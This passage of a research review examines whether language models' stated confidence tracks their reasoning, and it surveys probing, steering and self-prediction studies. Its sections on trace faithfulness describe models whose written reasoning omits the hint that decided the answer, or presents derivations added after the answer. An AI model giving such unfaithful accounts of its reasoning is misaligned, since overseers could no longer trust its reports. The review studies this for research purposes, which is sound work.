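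In the same test, GPT-5.5 got every scored case right, yet its confidence still varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence. Its confidence clearly tracked the evidence rather than correctness, but that evidence was in the question. The models returned only a diagnosis, a confidence figure and a note on whether they needed more information, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated a written argument.

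### Judged quality and assured wording

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with the quality of written arguments more directly. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated what score an essay deserved, one arguing for a score range and the other criticising the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated each contribution on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and cited evidence from the essay. The study measured confidence from the token probabilities of the argument, and neither debater stated a confidence or gave a final score.

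The rank correlations between confidence and the three ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.38 for the supporting argument and from 0.10 to 0.23 for the criticism. Even at the highest correlation, the rankings shared only about 15% of their variance. These figures are also higher than a typical measure of confidence would produce, because Keramati and colleagues calculated many features, such as the average or slope of the token probabilities over different parts of the text, and reported the strongest correlation for each rating. In a sample of 100 texts, the best of 50 independent features unrelated to quality would typically reach about 0.22 by chance. The chance figure would be lower for real features, which overlap, and for a larger sample, but the lowest reported correlations are still weak evidence of any relationship. The results also cover only essay scoring, and GPT-5-mini may favor assured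 prose.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people noticed fewer reasoning errors when a model's explanation sounded confident, although their trust in it and agreement with it stayed about the same. A confident tone may therefore cause a human judge to miss a flaw and also keep the model's own confidence high.

Repetition is another cue that has little to do with the strength of an argument. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, tended to give a wrong answer a higher token probability when the trace mentioned it more often. The researchers also had a model reason and answer again with its earlier attempts still in the conversation. After one round, the token probability of its answer was close to 1, but further rounds did not improve accuracy.

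If stated confidence followed the reasoning, it should fall most after flawed reasoning. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving on 200 wrong answers, sorted by hand into three types of error. One type was flawed reasoning without invented facts. Confidence generally fell after solving, but the change did not differ significantly between the types (p = 0.366). The changes varied widely within each type, so the sample might have been too small to detect a modest difference.

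### Whether the trace determined the answer

A trace can be unfaithful, meaning that the written argument didn't determine the answer. Researchers have tested for this since at least 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues truncated, paraphrased and added mistakes to traces from Claude models to see whether the answers changed. In another common test, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the model's output mentions using it.

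Sun and colleagues gave the models from their corruption experiment such a hint, a sentence saying that an authoritative professor had indicated the answer. They then looked at problems the model got wrong without the hint and right with it. On AIME problems, the 4B model trained on plain reasoning mentioned the hint in 49% of these cases, compared with 96% for the ReFIne model of the same size. In the remaining cases, the trace presented a derivation and didn't mention the hint, which had probably decided the answer.

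Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The open-weight reasoning models tested in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sometimes acknowledged a hint in the trace but not in the answer shown to the user.

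Cutting a reasoning trace short can show when a model settles on its answer. Gai and colleagues cut traces at every tenth of their length, had the model answer several times from each partial trace, and recorded how often it gave its final answer. They call this share confidence, but it measures agreement between answers rather than the confidence a model states. If agreement is high from the start, the later reasoning probably did not decide the answer. Traces in which agreement failed to rise steadily contained more flaws on all four datasets, but the difference was large only on commonsense questions (0.47 flaws per trace against 0.17). On MuSR, the averages were 1.14 and 1.05. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which confidence is high early in shortcut reasoning and rises more gradually in faithful reasoning.

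A trace can also change a model's stated confidence without changing its answer, as R1-Distill's trace about the council of 500 did. That trace may still have been a useful check, since a stronger case for Pericles might have changed the answer.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to a question under different conditions. The two reasoning traces were still 96% as similar as traces that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. Textual similarity is a crude measure, because a single "not" can reverse an argument, but the result makes it doubtful that the shared text determined these answers.

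Inserting mistakes into the reasoning seems to be the most direct test, but the written answer can distort it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) put errors into the final third of worked solutions to GSM8K problems and had Qwen 2.5-3B answer from them. The errors reduced accuracy by 76 points when the solutions ended with an answer line, but by only 4 when that line was removed. The test with the answer line had therefore mostly measured whether the model copied the stated answer.

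Garcia also gave models correct steps followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63–100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. In *ReFIne*, Sun and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and kept the final answer in the corrupted traces, so confidence may have stayed high because the models could still read the answer. They could check this by keeping the steps and replacing only the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reduces this problem by corrupting one step and removing everything after it, including any later answer line.

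A model that copies the answer line may still have needed the steps to find the answer. Garcia found that fewer than 5% of answers were fixed early while the model was writing. But a model that states its confidence at the end is reading a finished trace, as in the insertion tests, so it could base its confidence mainly on the last line even if it worked through every step to reach the answer.

A model's confidence can closely follow its written argument while giving little information about the computation behind the answer. Suppose two models simplify 16/64 and both write that dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. One did the division, while the other remembered the answer from its training data and added the working afterwards. Both arguments are valid, and each model could reasonably state 95% confidence. But the second model's figure reflects the quality of a division it never relied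 on. If that model misremembers the next fraction and writes an equally smooth derivation, a confidence based on the text may still be 95%.

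## Confidence signals inside the model

A model's activations might show whether it did the division it wrote down for 16/64. They might also contain an evaluation of the answer that the model didn't write down. When a model's weights are public, researchers can read and change these activations. In 2026 several teams used this access to look for the origin of stated confidence.

### Reading and changing activations

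A transformer processes text in layers. It holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for every token, and each layer adds to these vectors. A mechanism called attention lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Probes read the vectors. Researchers collect a vector $h$ for each of many answers, together with something they know about the answer, such as the confidence the model stated. They fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

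$$\hat{c}=w\cdot h+b$$

comes as close as possible to the stated confidence, and then test the fit on new answers. The usual score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in stated confidence that the probe predicts. The weights also define a direction, the one along which a change in $h$ alters the prediction fastest. A good score shows that the vector contains the information, but the model may never use it.

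To find out what a model uses, researchers change a vector and see whether the output changes. In activation steering, they subtract the average vector for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence answers, then add the difference to the vector in a new case. In patching, they damage the input, for instance by overwriting the answer so that the model can't judge it, then restore one original vector and check how much of the original confidence returns. In noising, they keep the input intact and replace one vector with an average over many cases to see whether the output depends on it. In a swap, they use a vector from a different question instead of an average.

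### Confidence on request or with the answer

A team at Google DeepMind used all these methods in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* to find out when a model computes its confidence. One hypothesis is that the model does this when asked, by looking back at the question and answer once it reaches the end of the prompt. The other is that it evaluates an answer automatically as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked.

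The team worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, a list of ten confidence classes adapted from Yoon and colleagues, and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. Gemma had to name a class immediately, without reasoning first. The vector at each position can depend only on the text up to that position, so any evaluation present at the line break must have arisen before the request for confidence.

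The researchers derived a steering direction from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the direction isn't just the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence in other answers, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. Steering worked best at layers 21–25 at the line break and at layers 30–35 at the final colon, the point of report. The effect therefore appeared earlier in the network at the line break, as the storage hypothesis predicts. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

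Patching gave the same order. When the team overwrote the answer, Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the line-break vector at layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the vector at the next token brought back none. The 24% is modest, but the overwritten answer was still affecting every other position.

The swap experiment tested whether the line-break vector carries information about confidence or only a record of the answer, which Gemma uses later to work out its confidence. The researchers took the vector from a low-confidence answer and inserted it after a high-confidence answer to a different question. Gemma's stated confidence dropped, though the prompt still contained the original question and answer. The opposite swap raised confidence. Because any foreign vector causes some disruption, the researchers also swapped vectors between answers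 with similar confidence as a control, and the directional shifts exceeded the effect of these swaps. The vector must therefore contain something about confidence that carries over to another question.

The team also blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace the route. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, and stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%. Most ratings still stayed the same in both cases, so other routes exist. With the long list of classes in the prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the tokens in between.

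A further test with the long prompt better indicates how much the ratings depend on the line break. Blocking every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings, compared with 40% when only the line break could still attend to it. The team describes stored confidence as the dominant pathway but allows that others contribute.

### What a stored evaluation implies

Under these conditions Gemma's confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. A model can therefore form a moderately informative evaluation without writing any reasoning, which counts against the idea that confidence has no basis without a trace. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did about as well on trivia when Yoon and colleagues removed its trace, and better with the trace. The main Gemma experiments can't show what produces that improvement because they suppress the trace.

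A stored evaluation also doesn't have to be specific to the model. In these runs, Gemma read an answer that the researchers had pasted into a new prompt, which opened by telling Gemma that the answer was its own. Writing and reading the same text produce the same vectors, but the texts differed here because the prompt Gemma first answered began with the instructions about confidence. The experiment shows that Gemma evaluates an answer while reading it, before anyone asks for a rating. Another model might evaluate the same answer in the same way, and Gemma might do the same with another model's answer.

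The stored signal depends on the answer as well as the question, so difficulty that all models share doesn't fully explain it. Probes predicted much less of Gemma's confidence from the token just before the answer ($R^2$ of about 0.2) than from the line break after it (about 0.75), and steering before the answer had no effect. Shared difficulty could still contribute to the signal. A low-confidence vector from an obscure question might lower confidence on other questions because it marks them as obscure.

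### More than token probability, but not more accurate

The DeepMind team tested whether Gemma's stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the lowest value and the values for the first and last tokens, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The line-break vector at layer 40 explained a further 38%. The team concludes that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, in line with Fleming and Daw's second-order model. Steering just before the answer also supports this conclusion. The vector there determines the answer's first token, so steering it should have changed stated confidence if that confidence were a simple readout.

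The 38% measures how well the vector predicts Gemma's stated confidence, not whether its answers are right. The average token probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than stated confidence did. So the additional component made Gemma's stated confidence differ from its token probabilities without making it more accurate. Layer 40 also comes well after the layers where steering and swapping at the line break worked best, so some of what the probe finds there may not affect stated confidence. Similarly, probes found confidence information at the next token, where steering had no effect.

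Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests what the additional component might be. Models answered a question and stated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained probes on the vector just after the answer, which the model computed before the option to abstain appeared. On 2,000 trivia questions with four options, a probe for the later choice reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe for correctness. Steering along a related direction also changed how often the model abstained.

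| Probe target, Gemma 4 31B | Last token of the question | Just after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Later choice to answer or abstain | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Correctness of the answer | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a report of how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is weak evidence for this by itself, because the later choice comes from the same weights and largely the same text as the stated confidence, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not have. A model that estimated its chance of being right as well as it could, and abstained when that estimate fell below some threshold, would also produce a gap.

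Kumaran raises this possibility and tests it by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability predicts. Across four models without reasoning and two datasets, the remainder predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49, about chance). Gemma 3 27B was one of the four models, so the part of its confidence that token probability doesn't predict may have little to do with whether its answers are correct.

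A mistaken belief could also explain that result, without any readiness to commit. If a model overrates its knowledge of geography, it will state high confidence on geography questions and stand by its answers, and the excess confidence will predict its choices but not its accuracy. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. The remainder test shows that the extra component doesn't help predict whether an answer is correct, but it can't show whether the model is estimating its correctness badly or representing something else.

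### When a trace comes before the answer

The DeepMind team repeated several of its experiments on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. The model generated up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and answer for each trivia question. The team then fed the whole response back to the model, which output a confidence class without further reasoning.

In Magistral, restoring the line-break vector after the response again brought back much of the confidence that the researchers had removed by overwriting the question, trace and answer. Swapping vectors shifted confidence in the expected direction, mainly upwards. Unlike in Gemma, noising the line-break vector by replacing it with an average had no more effect than doing the same at the control token, so Magistral could state its confidence without that vector.

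Probes suggest this is because the evaluation exists in several places after a written trace. Information about the confidence that Magistral would state grew along the trace and peaked at the trace's last token, where probes could read it about as easily as at the line break. The final colon can attend to the trace directly, so a missing vector at the line break need not matter.

That growth along the trace fits both the trace-reading and internal-signal accounts. A reader model can also better predict whether an answer will be correct as it reads more of the trace, so a probe trained on the reader's vectors might show the same rise. The experiment also covered a narrow range of confidence. Magistral rated about 92% of its 4,998 answers "Almost certain", so the low-confidence cases were the remaining 400 or so with any lower rating.

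The published results don't include attention blocking for Magistral, so they don't show whether the stored evaluation draws on the reasoning steps or only on the answer. In Gemma, the line break took in information from the answer, but the prompt contained no reasoning steps. To test this in a reasoning model, an experimenter would have to block the line break from attending to the trace, and also block the indirect route through the answer's tokens, which can attend to the trace and pass information on. If confidence then stayed the same, the model would be judging the answer from the question and its own knowledge. If confidence changed, the experimenter could then test which parts of the trace had affected it, such as the rejected candidates or the closing sentence.

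Kumaran also tested four reasoning models without access to their activations: Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence predicted the later choice to abstain better than it predicted correctness. The models' input included their reasoning trace both when they stated their confidence and when they chose whether to abstain. Confidence and choice could therefore align because both relied on the same cues in the trace, even if neither drew on a private signal.

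Kumaran had token probabilities for seven combinations. In four of them, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did. In the models without reasoning, token probability was generally the better measure. This difference is unsurprising, because token probability is less informative once the reasoning trace has reached an answer.

### Probes that outperform stated confidence

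If a vector contains information about correctness that the model fails to report, a probe should predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found this in five open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. After the models had answered, probes had higher AUROC than stated confidence by 0.10 for factual recall, 0.07 for mathematics and 0.15 for logic, and lower ECE by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18 respectively.

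The ECE comparison favours the probes, because Kale trained them on answers already marked right or wrong. Any predictor trained this way learns how often the model is right on average, while the model gave its percentages without such feedback. The AUROC gains are better evidence, since a general correction of overconfidence can't produce them. But a probe can also learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. It may then be detecting signs of difficulty in the vector that the model itself never used to evaluate its answer. A comparison across models is needed to test whether another model's vectors would predict correctness equally well.

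Probes don't always find much more than the model's outputs already contain. In Gemma 4, Kumaran's correctness probe did about as well as a combination of two stated confidence figures and the token probability. The information missing from Gemma's stated confidence was largely available in its output probabilities.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain information about how accurate they are but fail to report it. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In one prompt, they told the model to give only a solution. In another, they told it to state how confident it was that it could solve the problem, but not to solve it. They used a probe to predict, from the vectors at the end of the solution prompt, how often the model would be right in 50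 attempts. For the base version of Qwen, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. They used a second probe to predict stated confidence from the vectors at the end of the confidence prompt.

The cosine between the two probes' directions, which would be 1 if they were parallel and 0 if they were perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also have a cosine near zero, so the probes' directions were nearly unrelated.

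Some of the separation might come from differences between the tasks, because the main comparison used vectors from different prompts. Miao and Ungar's follow-up tests make it less likely that this explains all of the separation. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy from a common set of vectors, the probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its $R^2$. Still, the near-perpendicular directions partly restate the poor calibration, because if stated confidence hardly varies with accuracy, the directions that predict them will usually differ. The finding describes the mismatch inside the network but doesn't explain how it arose.

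They also report that reasoning makes the mismatch worse, which they call the reasoning contamination effect. Here they computed each direction as the average vector for high cases minus the average for low cases. The cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem.

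The name is misleading because Miao and Ungar took the vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The combined prompt asked for confidence first and the solution afterwards. Their result therefore concerns the effect of a pending request to solve a problem, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It isn't evidence that a written trace damages the confidence a model states after it, so it doesn't conflict with the benefits that Yoon and colleagues measured.

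Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set how strongly they steered each confidence report. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral and from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama. Calibrated figures could therefore be obtained from information in the model. But the estimates came from the researchers' probe, which was trained and adjusted on marked answers, and steering made the model output them. The probe was also trained to predict the model's average accuracy on a question, so even a perfect probe of this kind couldn't distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one on the same question.

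### Confidence in the model's own answer

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they substituted the correct one in the model's turn and measured the change in the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. Where the substitution sharply lowered that preference, they traced which connections between components were responsible. In both models, fewer than 1% of connections, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the effect.

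We would expect a correct answer to raise confidence, so the drop needs explaining. In one case, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of substitute across their Qwen cases. The table gives an example of each and the average change in a score for high over low ratings. This score started at about 10 in a related test.

| Substitute for the model's wrong answer | Example | Average change in score |
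|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

A correct answer lowered the model's confidence about as much as "board game" did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is true.

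This conclusion is limited because the researchers searched for the circuit only among confident errors where the correct answer had lowered confidence. The model had failed to recognise the truth in these cases, so the insensitivity to truth partly reflects how they were selected. The same search found a different circuit in cases where the correct answer raised confidence, and the two circuits shared none of their ten most important components. These small models may have one mechanism that favours their own answers and another that responds when they recognise a correct one.

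Weakening the first circuit improved calibration, but not all of the gain came from better self-knowledge. For Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, moderate steering reduced the ECE from 0.570 to 0.063 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146. Slightly stronger steering reduced the ECE further, to 0.020, but raised the Brier score to 0.161, which probably means that confidence had become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. At that strength, Llama was moving towards the hypothetical model Flat, which states its average accuracy after every answer.

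Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn. That effect can't explain the drop in confidence in the substitution results, because every answer there appeared in the model's turn, and confidence still fell when the answer was not the one Qwen had chosen. Qwen seems to have responded to whether it would give the answer itself, which depends on its weights. A model that would have answered "priest" might react differently to the same four substitutes. Such a signal would be specific to the model, as the internal-signal account requires, but on these questions it did not help the model recognise its errors.

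## Whether a model knows more about itself than other models do

To find out whether model-specific signals help a model judge itself, researchers compare its predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about the same model.

### Cross-prediction

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test of this kind, called cross-prediction. They trained a model, M1, to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether it would continue a number sequence with an even or odd number. They then trained a second model, M2, on the same facts about M1. Both had to answer without written reasoning. If M1 is better than M2 at predicting M1's behaviour on new datasets, it must be using something besides the training examples, because M2 was trained on those too.

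Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common response. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted to match.

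Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by self-simulation. It computes internally what it would answer, then checks whether that number is even. This would explain M1's advantage, since M1 runs the same weights that produce the answer. But a model can know what it would answer without knowing whether the answer is right. For example, a model that always gives the wrong capital for a country could predict that answer perfectly.

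The models also failed to predict behaviour that depended on long outputs, such as stories. A reasoning trace is a long output too, so these results give little reason to expect that a model can predict the outcome of its own trace.

### Predicting a near-identical model

M1 and M2 differ in their training data and habits, and this could affect how well each predicts M1. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore controlled for how similar the models were. They tested 21 open models without any extra training, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. For each pair they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model gave to the two sentences:

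$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

The second measure was the model's preference when asked, for example, which sentence was better English. The study then correlated model A's answers with model B's probabilities, the direct measure, for every combination of models, including A with itself. If A has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

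They found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers did not reliably match its own probabilities any better than this similarity predicted. Even within one model, the two measures agreed only weakly. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no privileged access.

However, this control is very strict. A near-twin probably shares most of the signals a model has about itself, so the comparison removes them. Song and colleagues show that models can't report what is unique to their own weights on these tasks, but a model could still know more about itself than an unrelated model does, which would be enough for the internal-signal account. Their models also hadn't been trained to predict their own behavior, and Binder's models needed that training.

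### Explanations by the model and by outsiders

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an advantage without special training, by testing how useful a model's explanations are to others. Eighteen models made binary decisions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained each decision. A separate predictor model then forecast the first model's decision on a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

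$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here Acc is the predictor's accuracy, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision.

| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage in points |
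|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage held in every family, but any plausible explanation gave most of the benefit. The outsiders were also at a disadvantage because they explained their own decisions and, unlike M2 in Binder's test, had not been trained on the other model's behaviour. An outsider shown many of that model's decisions might have learned which features the model weighs most and closed the two-to-four-point gap.

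Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that some of the advantage may come from the reasoning trace, which the outsiders did not see. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write such traces, had the smallest advantage, though it was still larger than chance would explain. In initial experiments, explanations also helped more when the model stated higher confidence. This could be because clear-cut cases are easier to explain and easier to be sure about.

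### One predictor for many models

Studies that predict correctness, not just behaviour, give less support for self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a single predictor trained on the past answers of many models. The predictor also worked for models outside its training data, including reasoning models, and beat predictors trained specifically on models from other families. We would expect this if the shared-difficulty account were right, because a predictor that has learned which questions are hard for language models can use that knowledge to predict a new model's correctness. But a predictor trained on many models also has more training data, so it could do better even if each model had some private knowledge of its own reliability.

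In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested what models say about their own abilities. Between February and April 2026, they asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 4,900 or so items from six benchmarks. For each item, a model wrote a brief explanation and then said yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without certain help. The help was the relevant passage for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the list of answer options for MMLU-Pro. The other four benchmarks covered legal contracts, scientific programming, and competition mathematics at two levels, which the paper calls MathBench and OmniMath.

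Two models can rank questions in the same order but differ in how readily they answer yes, and an ordinary correlation would understate their agreement. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each yes or no depends on whether a hidden score is above or below the model's own threshold. They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores a single factor common to all models would explain.

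On SQuAD, the first factor explained 55% of the variation and the second 29%. On MMLU-Pro, they explained 48% and 17%. Moran and Whiting conclude that on recall tasks the models share a scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. They suspect that the second factor on SQuAD partly reflects noise from models that gave the same answer to almost every question. Their conclusion fits less well on the legal questions, where the first two factors explained 36% and 31%. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, so the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

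A shared confidence scale could be appropriate, because the models also tended to get the same questions right. On SQuAD, the scale correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale for correctness, but the correlation fell to 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed about both their ability and the answer. Moran and Whiting infer that confidence follows surface signs of difficulty, such as length and vocabulary. Some of the fall is unavoidable, though, because leaving out the easiest and hardest questions weakens almost any correlation between two measures of difficulty.

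### When two models disagree about their ability

Suppose Claude says it can answer some questions and Gemini says it can't. If each model knows its own ability, Claude should be right and Gemini wrong on more of those questions than the reverse. Moran and Whiting measured this for every pair of models with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance. τ is 0 when the two differences are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

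The covariance of the same differences shows why this is a form of cross-prediction. Let $P_A$ be 1 if model A answers correctly and 0 if not, and let $C_A$ be 1 if A says yes and 0 if it says no. Then

$$\operatorname{cov}(P_A-P_B,\;C_A-C_B)=\bigl[\operatorname{cov}(P_A,C_A)+\operatorname{cov}(P_B,C_B)\bigr]-\bigl[\operatorname{cov}(P_A,C_B)+\operatorname{cov}(P_B,C_A)\bigr]$$

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence tracks its own performance, and the second how well it tracks the other model's. If the two are equal, the models' confidence tracks each other's performance as well as their own.

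The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgement with its own result. This removes only the second bracket. Outside MathBench, the real values were well below the shuffled ones, so nearly all the useful information in the confidence judgements was shared between models.

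The small positive values of τ were larger than chance would explain, but they disappeared when the researchers compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A difference in accuracy can produce a positive τ by itself. For example, a model that refuses every question and always says it can't answer will look self-aware next to a competent model, even though it hasn't judged any question individually.

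### Solving the problem to judge it

MathBench was the exception, since its τ stayed positive even between models of similar accuracy. When Moran and Whiting split the pairs by model type, the effect was significant only between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one, where the median τ was 0.129. They found from the explanations that reasoning models had often tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could, a behavior called inline solving.

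They counted inline solves with a simple program that looked for five features:

- concluding phrases such as "therefore"
- mathematical notation
- calculation words
- numbered steps
- a length of more than 120 words

The researchers counted an explanation with at least three of these as an attempted solution. The threshold is rough, and they checked it only by inspecting a sample, but they report a large difference between the two types of model.

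They expected no signal between two reasoning models because they thought both were calculating, not introspecting. But a model should also be able to learn about its own chances by attempting a problem. If one model gets stuck and the other finishes, the one that finishes should be more confident. The lack of a signal suggests instead that these models responded yes whenever they reached an answer, or that they mostly succeeded and failed on the same problems. Either way, the test would have few differences in confidence or performance from which to detect a signal.

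### Word counts against the model's own judgement

Moran and Whiting also tested whether the explanations contained information that the yes or no left out. They chose a typical model for each benchmark (two for SQuAD), asked it the confidence question 20 times per item, and used the share of yeses as a graded judgement. They compared this with the average judgement of all the models and with a simple statistical classifier that used features of the question and the explanation, such as length, digits and counts of words like "maybe", "because", "wait" and "stuck". The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

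| Benchmark and model | Model's own judgement | Average of all models | Question features | Question and explanation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
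| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |

The classifier beat the model's own judgement on LegalBench, MathBench and MMLU-Pro, and for one of the two models on SQuAD. Like Kale's probes, it had the advantage of training on marked answers. On LegalBench, a classifier using only features of the question reached 0.662, compared with 0.474 for Gemini Flash's own judgement. Much of the classifier's lead there therefore did not depend on Gemini Flash's explanations.

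Adding the explanation improved the classifier's prediction in every row except SciCode. An outsider can therefore use the explanation to help predict correctness, as the trace-reading account requires. But the useful cues depended on the subject. A classifier trained on one of the mathematics benchmarks kept some of its accuracy on the other, but was close to chance on factual questions. Like Podolak and Verma's reader test, the result also doesn't rule out a private signal that shapes the wording.

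The average judgement of all the models predicted a model's correctness better than its own judgement did in every row but one, where the two were nearly equal. This is good evidence that the same questions tend to be hard for different models, but it doesn't show that a model lacks self-knowledge. Averaging many judgements cancels out individual mistakes, so the average can be more accurate than a model's own judgement even if no other single model's judgement is. A comparison with one equally capable model would be fairer.

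### What the yes-or-no test leaves out

In the pairwise test, each model gave one yes or no per question. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure may both say yes, and the test then treats them as equally confident. Moran and Whiting avoided percentages because models from different companies use them differently, which would distort comparisons. That is reasonable, but it means the test detects self-knowledge only when it changes one model's answer and not the other's. The 20 repeated judgements recover some of this detail, though only for a few models.

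The paper's definition of individuated metacognition requires a model to assess its capabilities "without exercising those capabilities", so confidence that comes from inline solving can't qualify, however accurate it is. This makes sense for a program that has to choose a model before generating a full answer. It is less suitable as a general definition of metacognition, because people often judge whether they know a name by trying to recall it, and in Koriat's theory the ease of that attempt is a legitimate cue.

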